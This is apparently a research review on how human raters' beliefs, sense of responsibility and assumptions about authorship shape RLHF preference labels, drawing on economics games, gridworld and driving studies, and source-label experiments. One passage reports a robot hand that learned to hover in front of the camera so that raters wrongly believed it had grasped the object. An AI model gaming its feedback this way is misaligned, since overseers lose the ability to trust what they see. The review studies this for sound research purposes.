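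| Only the current pair, with a 50% chance that the two shares from the algorithm's decision would be swapped | 63.9% | 58.2% |

In a dictator game, the deciding players were no more generous when their choices would also train an algorithm that paid a future pair of strangers. They were less selfish when they had a stake in that pair's result and might receive the partner's share (58.7% against 73.0%, p < 0.001). A swap within the current pair had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant (63.9% against 70.3%, p = 0.087).

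Self-interest explains some of the change, because a dictator who might receive the partner's share has a financial reason to make it larger. Klockmann and colleagues calculated that self-interest alone should have raised the weight dictators gave to the partner's payoff by 0.1, on a scale where 0.5 means weighing both payoffs equally. The estimated weight rose by 0.29 when the dictator was getting less than the partner, and by 0.16 when the dictator was getting more. The first increase is clearly larger than self-interest alone would produce, but chance could explain the difference between the second increase and the predicted 0.1.

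The finding that strangers made no difference is also imprecise, because each group had only 30 to 34 dictators. A rough 95% interval runs from about 7 percentage points fewer selfish choices to 9 points more, so a small effect of concern for strangers could easily have gone undetected.

These results are consistent with the ultimatum-game experiments. Treiman and colleagues compared people who knew they were training an AI with people who had heard nothing about it, whereas Klockmann and colleagues had no uninformed group and so couldn't measure the effect of knowing. In the comparison both teams made, people behaved much the same whether the AI would later affect them or only someone else.

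People may also be teaching the AI to favor whoever is in their own position, which would explain both sets of results. Responders who rejected low offers were training an AI to treat future responders well, and dictators who chose selfishly were training an algorithm to treat future dictators well. If the shares might be swapped, dictators would then be more generous because they could no longer be sure of staying in the favored position. Neither team tested this explanation directly, although Klockmann and colleagues suggest that dictators may feel some kinship with other dictators.

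If raters do the same, they will teach a chatbot to suit people like themselves. A rater who writes software for a living might reward terse answers full of code, even though most of the chatbot's users are beginners. Describing the users would then help more than telling raters that many people will be affected. The swap also suggests asking raters to imagine that they might be any one of those users. But the dictators faced a real chance of losing money, and imagining the chance may not work as well.

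### One rater among thousands

Most raters supply only part of the data used to train a model. About 40 contractors supplied the data for the InstructGPT project, so each contributed about 2.5% of it on average. With 2,000 raters, the average share would be 0.05%, and a rater could reasonably think that one careless label will make no difference.

Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, used the same dictator game but varied how much of the algorithm's training data each dictator supplied. Some dictators supplied all of it, some supplied half alongside one earlier dictator, and some supplied 1% alongside 99 earlier dictators. The researchers call a person pivotal when that person's choices decide what the algorithm does.

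Dictators who supplied all the data chose the selfish option 70.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% for those who supplied half (p = 0.045) and 79.2% for those who supplied 1% (p = 0.025). In games where the partner would have earned more from the other option, the figures were 66.0%, 80.1% and 80.3%.

Dictators who supplied less of the data also had less influence on their own payment from the algorithm's decision, and they might have become more selfish to make up for it. To test this, Klockmann and colleagues added a group whose choices fully determined what an algorithm did for another pair but had no effect on the algorithm that decided their own pair's payment. These dictators chose selfishly 70.9% of the time, almost exactly as often as those who trained an algorithm for themselves. The researchers conclude that the feeling of responsibility mattered, not the money.

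The same 34 people serve as the baseline in both dictator-game papers, so an unusually generous baseline group would have affected both. The group that trained an algorithm for another pair makes this somewhat less of a concern, because it consisted of different people and had nearly the same average. Still, the groups were small, and some of the differences became weaker when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics. In the published version of the research, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025, European Economic Review) still conclude that large shared datasets give people an excuse for selfish choices.

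Supplying half the data had nearly the same effect as supplying 1% of it. If that pattern is real, most of the change happens as soon as someone else shares the responsibility. A rater who is one of 40 may then behave much like one of 2,000, and hiring a somewhat smaller team wouldn't restore the feeling of responsibility.

Dictators who expected others to be selfish tended to choose selfishly themselves. After making their choices, they predicted what the algorithm that paid them would do in three sample games, knowing that it had learned at least partly from other people. For each additional selfish prediction, a dictator's share of selfish choices was about 9 percentage points higher. But they may have assumed that other people were like them, so this isn't good evidence that a low opinion of the other raters makes someone careless.

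Raters seldom earn more for choosing one reply over another, so labeling has no exact counterpart to the selfish choices in these games. The closest is probably saving effort, for instance by choosing the reply that looks more polished without checking its facts. A rater may also favor the reply they enjoyed over the one that would help the user. If shared responsibility makes people less willing to give up money for a partner, it may also make them less willing to spend five minutes checking a claim for a stranger.

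Its effect on teaching is harder to predict. A rater who thinks that one label in 100,000 hardly matters has little reason to choose a worse answer to teach the AI something. In the earlier example with scores from 0 to 100, though, a rater who expects to be outnumbered has more reason to exaggerate. Treiman and colleagues never told participants how much of the training data would be theirs, so many may have imagined an AI that learned only from them. Adding "along with thousands of other raters" to the description might weaken the effect in that study.

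### Purpose and effort

Telling raters why their work matters may change how carefully they work without changing what they want the AI to learn. *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (Chandler and Kapelner, 2013) tested this with about 2,500 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who labeled cells in medical images. One group was told that they were labeling tumor cells to help medical researchers. The second was told nothing about the purpose. The third was also given no purpose, but was told that the requester would throw their labels away.

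Workers who knew about the medical purpose were more likely to take part and labeled more images than workers who were told no purpose, but the quality of their labels didn't differ significantly. Workers who believed their labels would be discarded labeled as many images as those told no purpose, but less accurately.

An inspiring purpose is safer to include in some task descriptions than in others. Workers who label tumor cells in medical images have no reason to prefer one answer because they want to help medicine. When raters compare chatbot replies, though, a stated purpose can also influence which reply they choose. Telling them "Your work will make AI safe for children" might well produce more labels than giving no explanation, but it would probably also push them toward cautious replies, even for questions from adults.

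Careless labels and labels meant to teach affect the reward model differently. Suppose careful raters choose answer A over answer B 80% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 1.39. If raters stop paying attention on a fifth of the comparisons and pick at random, A's share falls to 74% and the difference to 1.05, so the reward model still scores A higher. When raters choose the worse answer to teach a lesson, the preference can reverse, as it did with the two plans for Atlanta, and more data of the same kind would reinforce the reversal.

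### "Training" and "evaluation" on the same chatbot answers

None of the experiments on training and purpose described here used chatbot answers. They suggest that a rater who reads "the assistant will learn from your choices" could be stricter about faults than one who reads "we are measuring the assistant", but we can't estimate the size of any such effect on chatbot ratings from a game about splitting $10.

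Existing labeling projects don't show how the stated purpose alone affects labels, because requesters who change the purpose often change the rules too. OpenAI did this between training and evaluation for InstructGPT, so the new rules could fully explain any difference between the two sets of labels. Anthropic's instructions told raters not to teach the AI bad behavior, which made teaching part of the task. Raters who follow that instruction are applying a rule, so their labels don't show what they would have done if the description had only mentioned training.

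A direct test would give randomly chosen raters the same pairs of answers and the same rules, and change only the sentence that says what the labels are for. Each rater should see one version, since the effect of training an AI can last for days. Some pairs should compare a better answer that has a bad habit with a worse answer that doesn't, as in the Atlanta example. If raters are trying to teach the AI, telling them that their labels will train it should change their choices on those pairs much more than on pairs where neither answer has a bad habit. If telling them this only makes them work harder, they should agree more with careful experts on both kinds of pair.

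Whether raters label differently for training and evaluation matters even to a company that is happy for them to teach the assistant. Suppose 62% of raters choose the excellent plan when they are measuring the assistant, but only 38% do when they are training it. A policy that learns perfectly from the training labels will write the dull plan, then lose 62% of its comparisons against the excellent one in the evaluation. The company might blame the training algorithm, even though it learned correctly from the labels.

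## What raters believe the AI can do

Raters often have to judge an action before anyone knows how it will turn out, whether they are measuring an AI or teaching it. Suppose a rater compares two clips of a self-driving car at a fork. In one, the car takes a fast road along a cliff edge. In the other, it takes a slower road inland. The fast road is better only if the car can drive it. A rater who thinks the car steers well may choose the cliff road, while one who expects it to go over the edge will choose the inland road, even though both want a quick trip without a crash.

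In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025, published in a journal in 2026), Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues use the example of a cliff road to argue that preference models should include what the rater believes the AI can do. They ask whether these beliefs change the labels people give, and which beliefs a requester should want raters to have.

### Putting beliefs into the preference model

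Their model uses a quantity called advantage. The advantage of an action is how much better the agent can expect to do by taking that action and then acting as usual, compared with acting as usual from the start. It is positive if the action is better than the agent's usual behavior and negative if it is worse.

Here, "as usual" means the way the rater believes the agent behaves. Let V̂(s) be the total reward that the rater expects the agent to collect from position s onward, and Q̂(s, a) the total the rater expects if the agent starts with action a. The advantage of that action is

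Â(s, a) = Q̂(s, a) − V̂(s).

Adding up the advantages of all the actions in each clip gives two totals, Â_A and Â_B, and the formula for the rater's choice has the familiar shape:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(Â_A − Â_B).

The regret model is the special case in which the rater believes the agent always acts optimally. V̂ and Q̂ then equal the best achievable values, V\* and Q\*, and the advantage is the negative of regret. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tested this model on the delivery game.

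The two models make different predictions about the cliff road. A perfect driver loses nothing by taking it, so the regret model predicts that most raters will prefer it, even if they have just watched the car hit a wall. In the belief-based model, Q̂ for the cliff road includes the rater's estimate of the chance of a crash.

### How an optimistic rater trains the worse action

A simpler choice shows how raters pass a mistaken belief on to the trained agent. Suppose the agent can take a risky action, which gives a reward of +1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails, or a safe action, which always gives 0. If the chance of success is p, the risky action's average reward is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so it beats the safe action only when p is above 50%.

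A rater who believes the agent succeeds 90% of the time values the risky action at 0.8. If the agent really succeeds 40% of the time, that action is worth −0.2. Both actions start from the same position, so V̂ cancels out, leaving only the 0.8. The formula predicts that raters with this belief will choose the risky action 69% of the time. The reward model then scores the risky action above the safe one, and the trained agent takes it and loses 0.2 on average.

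The table repeats the calculation for other beliefs. The true chance of success is 40% in every row.

| Believed chance of success | Value the rater gives the risk | Share choosing the risk | Action the agent learns | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.8 | 31% | Safe | 0 |
| 40% (correct) | −0.2 | 45% | Safe | 0 |
| 55% | 0.1 | 52% | Risky | 0.2 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 69% | Risky | 0.2 |
| 100% (flawless agent) | 1.0 | 73% | Risky | 0.2 |

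The size of a rater's error matters less than whether it changes which action looks better. If the true chance of success is 40%, a rater who says 10% is off by 30 percentage points but still favors the right action, while a rater who says 55% is off by only 15 points and trains the wrong one. If the true chance were 60%, a rater who believed it was 10% would teach the agent to avoid a risk worth taking.

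More labels don't help if all the raters share the same mistaken belief about how often the agent succeeds. Their preferences are clear, since they would all choose the safe action if they knew the real rate.

### How much return a wrong belief can cost

Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. If δ measures the mismatch between the rater's beliefs and an ideal set of beliefs, the trained agent loses at most

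δ / (1 − γ)

in total reward. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about the future: a reward one step later counts γ times as much, a reward two steps later γ² times as much, and so on.

The denominator comes from adding up repeated mistakes. Suppose a wrong belief causes a loss of at most δ on each decision. After discounting by γ, the loss is up to δ on the first decision, γδ on the second, γ²δ on the third, and so on. This infinite series adds up to δ/(1 − γ). With the simulation's discount factor of 0.7, the total is at most about 3.3 times δ. With a factor of 0.99, it could be as much as 100 times δ.

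The guarantee covers only harm from mistaken beliefs, so it holds only if raters choose as the belief-based model describes and the training process recovers their values from the labels without adding errors. Real projects violate both conditions to some extent. For example, raters who misread the question, get tired or try to please the requester make mistakes that δ doesn't include.

Even when the assumptions hold, the bound can be far above the actual loss. In the example with the 90% belief, if δ is 1 (the gap between 0.8 and −0.2) and the discount factor is 0.7, the bound is 3.3. The agent loses 0.2 if it faces the choice once, and about 0.67 if it faces the same choice at every step forever. For the pessimist who believes 10%, the gap is 0.6 and the bound is 2, but the loss is zero.

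An appendix gives a tighter bound that weights each mismatch by how often the agent reaches the situation. If the risky choice makes up 5% of the situations the agent meets, and the rater is right about all the others, the average mismatch falls to 0.05 and the bound to about 0.17, while the actual loss would be about 0.03. The theorem therefore shows that nearly correct beliefs can do little harm, but a requester can't use it to predict how much a particular misconception will reduce the reward.

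### When the matched belief did not win

The researchers also ran a simulation in a gridworld, a small map that an agent crosses one square at a time. They varied how noisy the agent's behavior was and what the simulated raters believed about it, then trained agents on the resulting labels. Labels from raters who assumed the agent was flawless often led to worse policies than labels from raters whose beliefs matched its real ability.

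One exception was at a noise level of 0.1, where labels from raters with the matched belief led to a score of 1.47, while labels from raters who believed the agent was optimal led to 3.11.

This defeat wasn't narrow, and the theorem can't explain it. A rater with ideal beliefs has a δ of zero, so the bound allows no loss and no other belief should do better. Something outside the theorem's assumptions must have caused the result, such as too few labels, an error in learning from them, or chance. At a low noise level, the optimal-agent belief is also only slightly wrong, so its mismatch may have done too little harm to outweigh these other factors. When an agent rarely fails, correcting raters' small overestimate of it may therefore matter less than collecting better data.

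The simulated raters followed the belief-based formula because the researchers programmed them to. The simulation is evidence about what happens if people choose this way, but finding out whether they do requires an experiment with people.

### Watching the car drive first

In that experiment, Dandekar and colleagues gave participants different impressions of a car's ability before asking for their driving preferences. One group watched a video of safe driving, another watched a video of unsafe driving, and a control group watched no video. If beliefs about the car's ability affect preferences, people who have seen safe driving should be more willing to accept a risky route.

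Of 259 participants, 146 remained after a first round of exclusions and 138 were in the final analysis. The preferences of the two video groups differed significantly (p = 0.015), with an effect size (Cliff's delta) of 0.31. Cliff's delta is the chance that a random person from one group scores higher than a random person from the other, minus the chance of the reverse. Without ties, 0.31 means the person from the higher-scoring group would score higher about 66% of the time.

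Neither video group differed significantly from the control group, so the experiment can't show whether the safe video made people bolder, the unsafe one made them more cautious, or both. The lack of a significant difference isn't strong evidence against either effect. A rough calculation suggests that if the control group were exactly halfway between the two video groups, and each group had 46 people, each comparison with the control group would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting the difference.

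A bigger concern is that the researchers analyzed only the answers that participants gave with high confidence. There is a reasonable case for dropping the rest, since guesses add noise, and Anthropic's researchers also discarded the weakest preferences when they trained their assistant. But participants reported their confidence after watching the video, so the video could have affected which answers were kept.

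If people are torn between a fast route and a safe one, dropping unsure answers could create a difference between the two groups even if both chose the fast route equally often. People who have just seen good driving might feel sure when they choose the fast route and unsure when they choose the safe one, while those who have seen bad driving might feel the opposite. The filtered answers would then differ between the groups, although only their confidence had changed. Reporting the result with all answers included, next to the filtered one, would show how much it depends on dropping the unsure answers.

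Averaging each participant's answers is easier to defend because several answers from one person aren't independent. But an average can hide that an effect is large on one driving scene and absent on the rest, which matters to a requester who wants to know which comparisons are vulnerable.

Participants might also have guessed the aim, since those who watched a car drive badly and then answered questions about risky driving could easily have seen a connection. But each person saw at most one video, so nobody could compare the two versions. The difference between the groups is also fairly large for a demand effect. A Cliff's delta of 0.31 corresponds to about 0.56 standard deviations, assuming normal distributions. De Quidt and colleagues produced a gap that large only when they explicitly asked participants for a favor.

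The unsafe video may instead have made crashes in general more vivid, without changing what people thought this car could do. This explanation is harder to rule out. To test it, a fourth group could watch a different car drive badly. If they became just as cautious about the first car, the effect would be due to fear of crashes rather than beliefs about what the first car could do.

### Slippery ground and a careful elf

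A larger experiment measured raters' beliefs as well as their feedback. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026), 211 people, mostly undergraduates, helped plan routes for Elfie, a character trying to reach a cookie without falling into a hole. A randomly chosen half read a short text saying that the ground was stable and cliff edges were safe. The other half read that the tiles were extremely slippery and Elfie could slide off an edge.

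The goal was the same for everyone, but the text changed the best route. To calculate routes, the researchers subtracted 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall. On slippery ground, they gave Elfie a one-in-three chance of slipping into a hole from any tile beside one. Each step beside a hole therefore loses about 33 points on average, so a long detour is worthwhile on slippery ground but wastes steps on stable ground.

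After reading the text, participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a path beside the edge. They then gave three kinds of feedback: choosing between two routes, dragging parts of a route to correct it, and placing obstacles that stopped Elfie and forced a new plan. The researchers scored each kind by how close the resulting routes were to the best ones for stable or slippery ground.

Participants who read that the ground was slippery gave feedback that was about one standard deviation more cautious. This happened whether the map showed dry grass or ice, and the effect didn't differ significantly between the three kinds of feedback. A developer who suspects that raters misunderstand an agent's surroundings therefore can't expect to solve the problem by asking for corrections instead of choices.

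The measured belief accounts for only part of the shift. Participants' ratings of the risk accounted for about 0.59 of the 1.07 standard deviations on the grassy maps and 0.33 of 0.99 on the icy maps. The rest may reflect compliance, or beliefs that a single five-point question did not capture. Shaheen and colleagues tried to limit compliance by describing the ground without saying which route to choose. However, the danger text opened with "BE CAREFUL!" and the safe one with "Relax", which are close to instructions.

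Another problem with splitting the effect this way is that the researchers randomly assigned which text people read, but not how much they believed it. A naturally cautious person may both rate slipping as more likely and prefer a detour, which would make the belief look more influential than it is. The researchers reduced this problem by accounting for each person's earlier risk ratings and a route they had drawn before reading the text.

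This experiment changed beliefs about the ground, whereas the driving videos concerned the driver. The two can have the same effect on how a rater judges a route, because an edge is dangerous if the tiles are slippery or if the elf is clumsy. The difference is that more training might make Elfie less clumsy, but it won't make the tiles less slippery.

### The same step, praised and punished

People also adjust their feedback to what they have seen the learner do before. In an experiment in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), participants trained a virtual dog to walk quickly to a yellow tile without crossing green ones. They read that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and saw examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles, an alright dog took a detour around them, and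 a good dog took the shortest path that avoided them.

Each participant watched three runs and rated every step on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise). In the first two runs, the dog behaved as badly or as well as described. In the third, every dog took the detour, so the first step of that run was identical for everyone and only the dog's history differed.

| Dog's earlier behavior | Mean rating of the same step | Median | What advantage predicts |
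|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24.0 | Praise, because the dog has improved |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | About zero, because nothing has changed |
| Good | −10.8 | −18.0 | Punishment, because the dog has got worse |

People rated the bad dog's step significantly higher than the other two dogs' steps. MacGlashan and colleagues explain this with the advantage function. In their account, people rate an action relative to the learner's current behavior, so they praise a bad dog for a mediocre step but scold a good dog for it.

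The middle row fits less well. A dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of zero, but participants clearly punished it, at least as much as they punished the good dog that had got worse. Perhaps they also compared the step with the best possible one, or were losing patience with a dog that had ignored two rounds of scolding. In either case the dog's history affected the ratings, but the advantage function describes them only roughly.

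An algorithm that treats such feedback as a fixed measure of quality can learn the wrong behavior. To demonstrate this, the researchers trained a robot with an older algorithm. They rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball, and later rewarded it only once for the same behavior. Because the later reward was smaller, the algorithm lowered the value it assigned to staying still, and the robot moved away. With the researchers' own algorithm, which treats feedback as advantage, the robot learned five behaviors in under two minutes each, but the only trainer was one of the researchers.

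Pairwise comparisons avoid part of this problem. When a rater chooses between two actions from the same position, the agent's usual performance, V̂, is the same for both and cancels out, as in the example with the risky action. A rater who thinks poorly of a chatbot may score every reply generously for effort without changing which of two replies they prefer. But Q̂ doesn't cancel out, so the rater's expectations about what the agent will do next can still reverse the choice.

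### Mistakes about what the AI has already done

Raters can also be wrong about behavior they have just watched. In 2017, researchers used human feedback to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand instead learned to hover between the camera and the object, which made it look to raters as if it had grasped the object. Because raters approved of this behavior, training reinforced it.

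Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose that developers model what raters believe they saw and use that to interpret their feedback. Suppose a rater approves of a robot because its empty hand appears to be holding an object. If an algorithm assumes that the rater knew the hand was empty, it will infer that the rater likes a hand in front of the camera. If it accounts for the rater's mistaken belief, it can infer that the rater values grasping, and the same label then teaches the robot to pick things up.

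Feedback can remain ambiguous even when the developer knows exactly what the rater believed. Suppose that in every video the rater thinks the hand either grasps the object and lifts it, or does neither. The developer then can't tell from the labels whether the rater cares about the grasp or the lift. To find out, the developer would need a video in which the rater believes one happened without the other.

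Nobody has an exact model of a rater's beliefs, so Lang and Forré also study a weaker requirement, that the developer's model only be broad enough to cover the true one. They tentatively suggest building it from the internal representations of a large AI model adapted to mimic raters' beliefs. But a capable AI model might represent the hand as empty even when the rater believes otherwise. To interpret the label correctly, the developer needs to find the part of the AI model that represents the rater's mistake, which may be hard without already knowing what the mistake is.

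In a simple setting, an algorithm can separate people's goals from their false beliefs by learning the two separately. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the same square. One falsely believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the far side of the map, so the two people made different choices between fragments of the robot's path. The algorithm learned a reward for each square and an estimate of how promising each person thought it was to be there. The false belief was captured in the estimates, and the algorithm recovered the same reward from both people.

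A developer could then train the robot on the shared reward and leave out the imaginary passage. However, the simulated people made their choices using the same formula the algorithm assumed. An ordinary reward model for a chatbot also gives each complete reply a single score, so it cannot separate a rater's beliefs from its estimate of quality.

### Beliefs about an AI that keeps changing

The flight example shows how an accurate belief can go out of date. In 2022, Anthropic's raters correctly believed that the assistant had no internet access. A rater who still believes this will mark down a correct fare from an assistant with live search. The rater is wrong about how the assistant got the number, so the mistake is more like the robot hand case than the cliff road case. A rater who can check a complete reply has little need to predict what the assistant can do.

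Forecasts matter more for a coding agent, because raters may have to compare plans or half-finished work. Suppose an agent can rewrite a faulty module or add a small patch. A successful rewrite is worth 10 points, a failed one loses 5, and the patch is worth 3. The rewrite is the better plan if the agent succeeds more than about 53% of the time.

A rater whose experience comes from an older version may put the rewrite's chance of success at 40%, which makes the rewrite worth 1 point. If the current version succeeds 80% of the time, the rewrite is actually worth 7 points. The belief-based formula predicts that raters with the old belief will choose the rewrite 12% of the time, while raters with the correct belief will choose it 98% of the time. Training on the first group's labels would teach a capable agent to keep adding patches.

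Pooling the two groups doesn't recover the true difference of 4 points. In an equal mixture, the rewrite wins 55% of comparisons, which corresponds to a score advantage of only 0.2. A single dataset can mix the two groups if the requester collects labels over many months or reuses old ones for a new model. The labels would not show that the raters had different agents in mind.

Raters also have to form their beliefs from a few examples. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) showed people a model's response to one question and asked whether it changed what they expected on another. For instance, a person may expect a model that answers college physics questions to manage elementary math, but conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature. This is a sensible way to judge a physics student, but it works less well if an AI's abilities don't go together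 the way a person's do. A rater who has seen a coding agent fix ten small bugs may then have learned little about whether it can rewrite a module.

Experience won't necessarily correct raters who underestimate an agent. As Shaheen and colleagues point out, a cautious person may prevent an agent from ever attempting the action that would reveal how safe it is. If raters always choose the patch, they train the agent to offer patches, and later raters see few rewrites that could show them it has improved. Overestimates should be easier to correct if raters can recognize failures, because the agent keeps attempting the task and failing where they can see it.

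It's also unclear whether raters should judge by the agent's current ability or by the ability it will have after training, since their labels will shape a later version that may succeed where the current one fails. If an agent completes 40% of rewrites today and raters judge by that figure, they may steer it away from the practice that would have raised its success rate to 80%. If they assume 80% and the improvement never comes, they will have trained the agent to attempt work it can't finish. The requester can estimate the agent's success rate after training better than the raters can, but its estimate depends partly on labels it hasn't yet collected.

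Keeping raters up to date about what the AI has learned can help in simple tasks. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, use the term "teacher-model drift" for the growing gap between what a learner has learned and what its teacher thinks it has learned. In their example, one family member teaches a household robot where the mug goes when setting the table, and another, who was away at the time, later wastes time teaching it the same thing.

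In one study, 101 people took turns with a simulated second teacher to teach a learner. In some rounds the learner gave no updates, in others it summarized what it believed, and in others it chose the statement that would best correct the human teacher's beliefs about it. The tailored statements brought the learner closest to the right goal by the end. But counting only the progress made in the participants' own turns, tailored statements beat no updates and did not beat the plain summary. A plain list of what the current model can do may therefore give a labeling project much of the benefit of tailored statements, without anyone working out what each rater misunderstands.

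## What raters believe about the source of an answer

A rater can know exactly what an assistant is able to do and still judge its answer by who or what they think wrote it. Suppose a user writes that a canceled flight will make them miss a funeral, and the reply consoles them at length. A rater may find the reply kind if they think a person wrote it but hollow if they think a chatbot did.

Raters can have beliefs about who or what wrote an answer, what the AI is trying to do, and how good AI is in general. Beliefs about authorship are the easiest to study because researchers can attach a source label, a statement of who or what produced an answer, to any text. If all participants read the same text but half see a false label, the two groups differ only in what they believe about the source.

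### True and false labels on the same text

Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, asked workers on Mechanical Turk to choose between a human text and an AI text on the same subject. Some pairs set the introduction to a Wikipedia article beside the AI's rephrasing of it. Others were news summaries or persuasive paragraphs. One group saw no labels, another saw true labels, and a third saw swapped labels, so the AI's text appeared as "Human Generated". The researchers collected 16,200 judgments.

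| Task | Human text chosen, no labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Worth of the "human" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% | 0.69 |
| Summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% | 0.81 |
| Persuasion | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% | 0.67 |

The last column is calculated with the Bradley-Terry formula. Let q be the human text's score advantage without labels, and b the amount it gains when it is labeled "human" and the other text is labeled "AI". The score difference is then q + b with true labels and q − b with swapped labels. For rephrasing, the two shares correspond to differences of 0.61 and −0.77, so b is 0.69 and q is −0.08. The unlabeled choices imply a q of −0.05, which is close, so a single constant describes the label's effect on this task well. A gain of 0.69 would turn an even split into 67% to 33% in favor of the text labeled "human".

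The paper's abstract describes the preference as "over 30%", but this is a relative increase. The rise from 48.8% to 64.8% is 16 percentage points.

The workers who saw no labels also had beliefs about authorship, because the researchers asked them to guess which text a human had written before they chose the one they preferred. They guessed correctly about half the time for rephrasing and persuasion and 57% of the time for summaries. Their guesses were statistically related to their preferences. Workers in the labeled groups saw the words "Human" and "AI" side by side on the screen and could have inferred what the study was about.

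The label had a smaller effect on readers of fiction. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), evaluators chose whether a human or an AI story better matched a literary style. People chose the AI story 47.8% of the time with true labels and 61.5% with swapped ones, a label effect of about 0.28. AI models given the same task were more biased than people. They chose the AI story 29.8% of the time with true labels, and swapping the labels raised this by 34.3 points. A requester who hides the source from human raters therefore has at least as much reason to remove it from an AI judge's prompt.

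### Comfort from a person or from a machine

Much of the research on source labels concerns emotional support, where people may care who is speaking as well as what they say. Yin and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, had people describe a difficult situation and read a reply written by a person or by Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time. The label on the reply could be true or false. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* summarizes the results: the AI's replies generally did better, but people felt more heard when they believed a person had replied. When the labels were true, the two sources did equally well, so the AI label hurt the AI's replies about as much as their better writing helped them.

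*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 people shared an emotional experience and received a reply written by an AI. The researchers told them that either an AI or a person had written it. Participants rated the supposedly human replies as more empathic and supportive. Some suspected, without being told, that the person had used AI to help write the reply, and the more they believed this, the less empathic they found it.

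The first of these studies found an effect of 0.34 standard deviations. A student project by Zhao (2025), *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated it with 272 people and a newer model and found an effect of 0.47, with a rough 95% interval from 0.23 to 0.71. That interval is too wide to show that the effect has grown, but the replication makes it unlikely that the original result was specific to one model. The label significantly changed ratings of shared feeling and of care, but its effect on ratings of understanding was smaller and could have been due to chance.

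One explanation for the pattern is effort. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* says that, unlike a chatbot, a friend who listens to someone's troubles gives up time and emotional energy. The same words can therefore mean more coming from a friend.

Paid raters, however, usually judge replies to someone else. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, the 556 raters were likewise not the people seeking comfort, and they preferred the AI's replies even when they knew which ones the AI had written.

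In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) also used outside raters, who read advice for a friend facing a breakup. GPT-4 had written half of the advice, and all of it was shown with a human label, an AI label or no label. In the first experiment, the label had no significant effect on any rating among the 641 people analysed. But the researchers had excluded another 288 who failed to recall their instructions, including what they had been told about authorship.

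In the second experiment, with 500 people, the researchers repeated the label on every page and added a small picture of a person or a robot. Advice labeled as AI scored 0.26 standard deviations lower for quality and 0.21 lower for shared emotion. The difference between the experiments may be smaller than it looks, because the label's effect on quality in the first experiment had a p value of 0.038, which missed the researchers' strict threshold of p < 0.01. In both experiments, the actual author mattered more than the label. The AI's advice scored 0.41 and 0.53 standard deviations higher for quality than the human advice.

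*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for medical advice. People rated the same advice as more empathic (by 0.27 standard deviations) and more reliable (by 0.28), but no easier to understand, when it was labeled human rather than AI. They rated advice labeled as the joint work of a person and an AI no higher than advice labeled AI alone.

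### How large the effect is on average

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) gives the broadest estimate, from a meta-analysis of 440 effects from 76,142 people. It covers consumers' responses to AI of all kinds, including text, investment tools and robots. On average, people responded less favorably to AI than to a human by 0.21 standard deviations. The effects varied so much that, if they follow a bell curve, about a third favor AI.

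*Descriptive Statistics*, a file of results from the same meta-analysis, shows a larger bias when each participant saw both an AI and a human (0.38 standard deviations) than when different people saw each (0.19). The label in Zhu and colleagues' rephrasing task, where workers also saw both sources, had an effect of about 0.38 by the usual conversion. In the meta-analysis, AI came out 0.27 standard deviations behind a human expert but level with a non-expert. A "human" label may therefore affect a rater who imagines a doctor differently from one who imagines a stranger on the internet.

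Raters also imagine details about the AI. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested news headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label "AI-generated" made headlines seem less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. Altay and Gilardi think this happened because people assumed AI had done the whole job. A more exact label might therefore have reduced perceived accuracy less.

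An author label can change what readers infer about a text without much changing how they rate it. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) gave 254 people a very short story written by an AI, labelled with a human name, an AI's name or no author. The typical estimate of the time spent writing it was 148 minutes under the human name and six minutes under the AI's. Average ratings were similar, at 4.72 out of 7 with the human name, 4.52 with the AI's and 4.37 with no name. The study was too small to detect an effect of this size, so its results are compatible with no penalty for the AI label or with the small penalties found in other experiments. Readers who disliked AI were less willing to recommend the story under the AI's name, while those who liked AI showed no such difference.

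### When both answers come from an AI

In most RLHF projects, a model wrote both answers and the raters know it. A belief about the source then often has nothing to change. Suppose b_A and b_B are what the rater's beliefs about the source add to or take from each answer's score:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic((r_A + b_A) − (r_B + b_B)).

If knowing that an AI wrote both answers lowers a rater's scores for A and B by the same amount, these two effects, b_A and b_B, cancel, and the rater's choice depends only on the texts.

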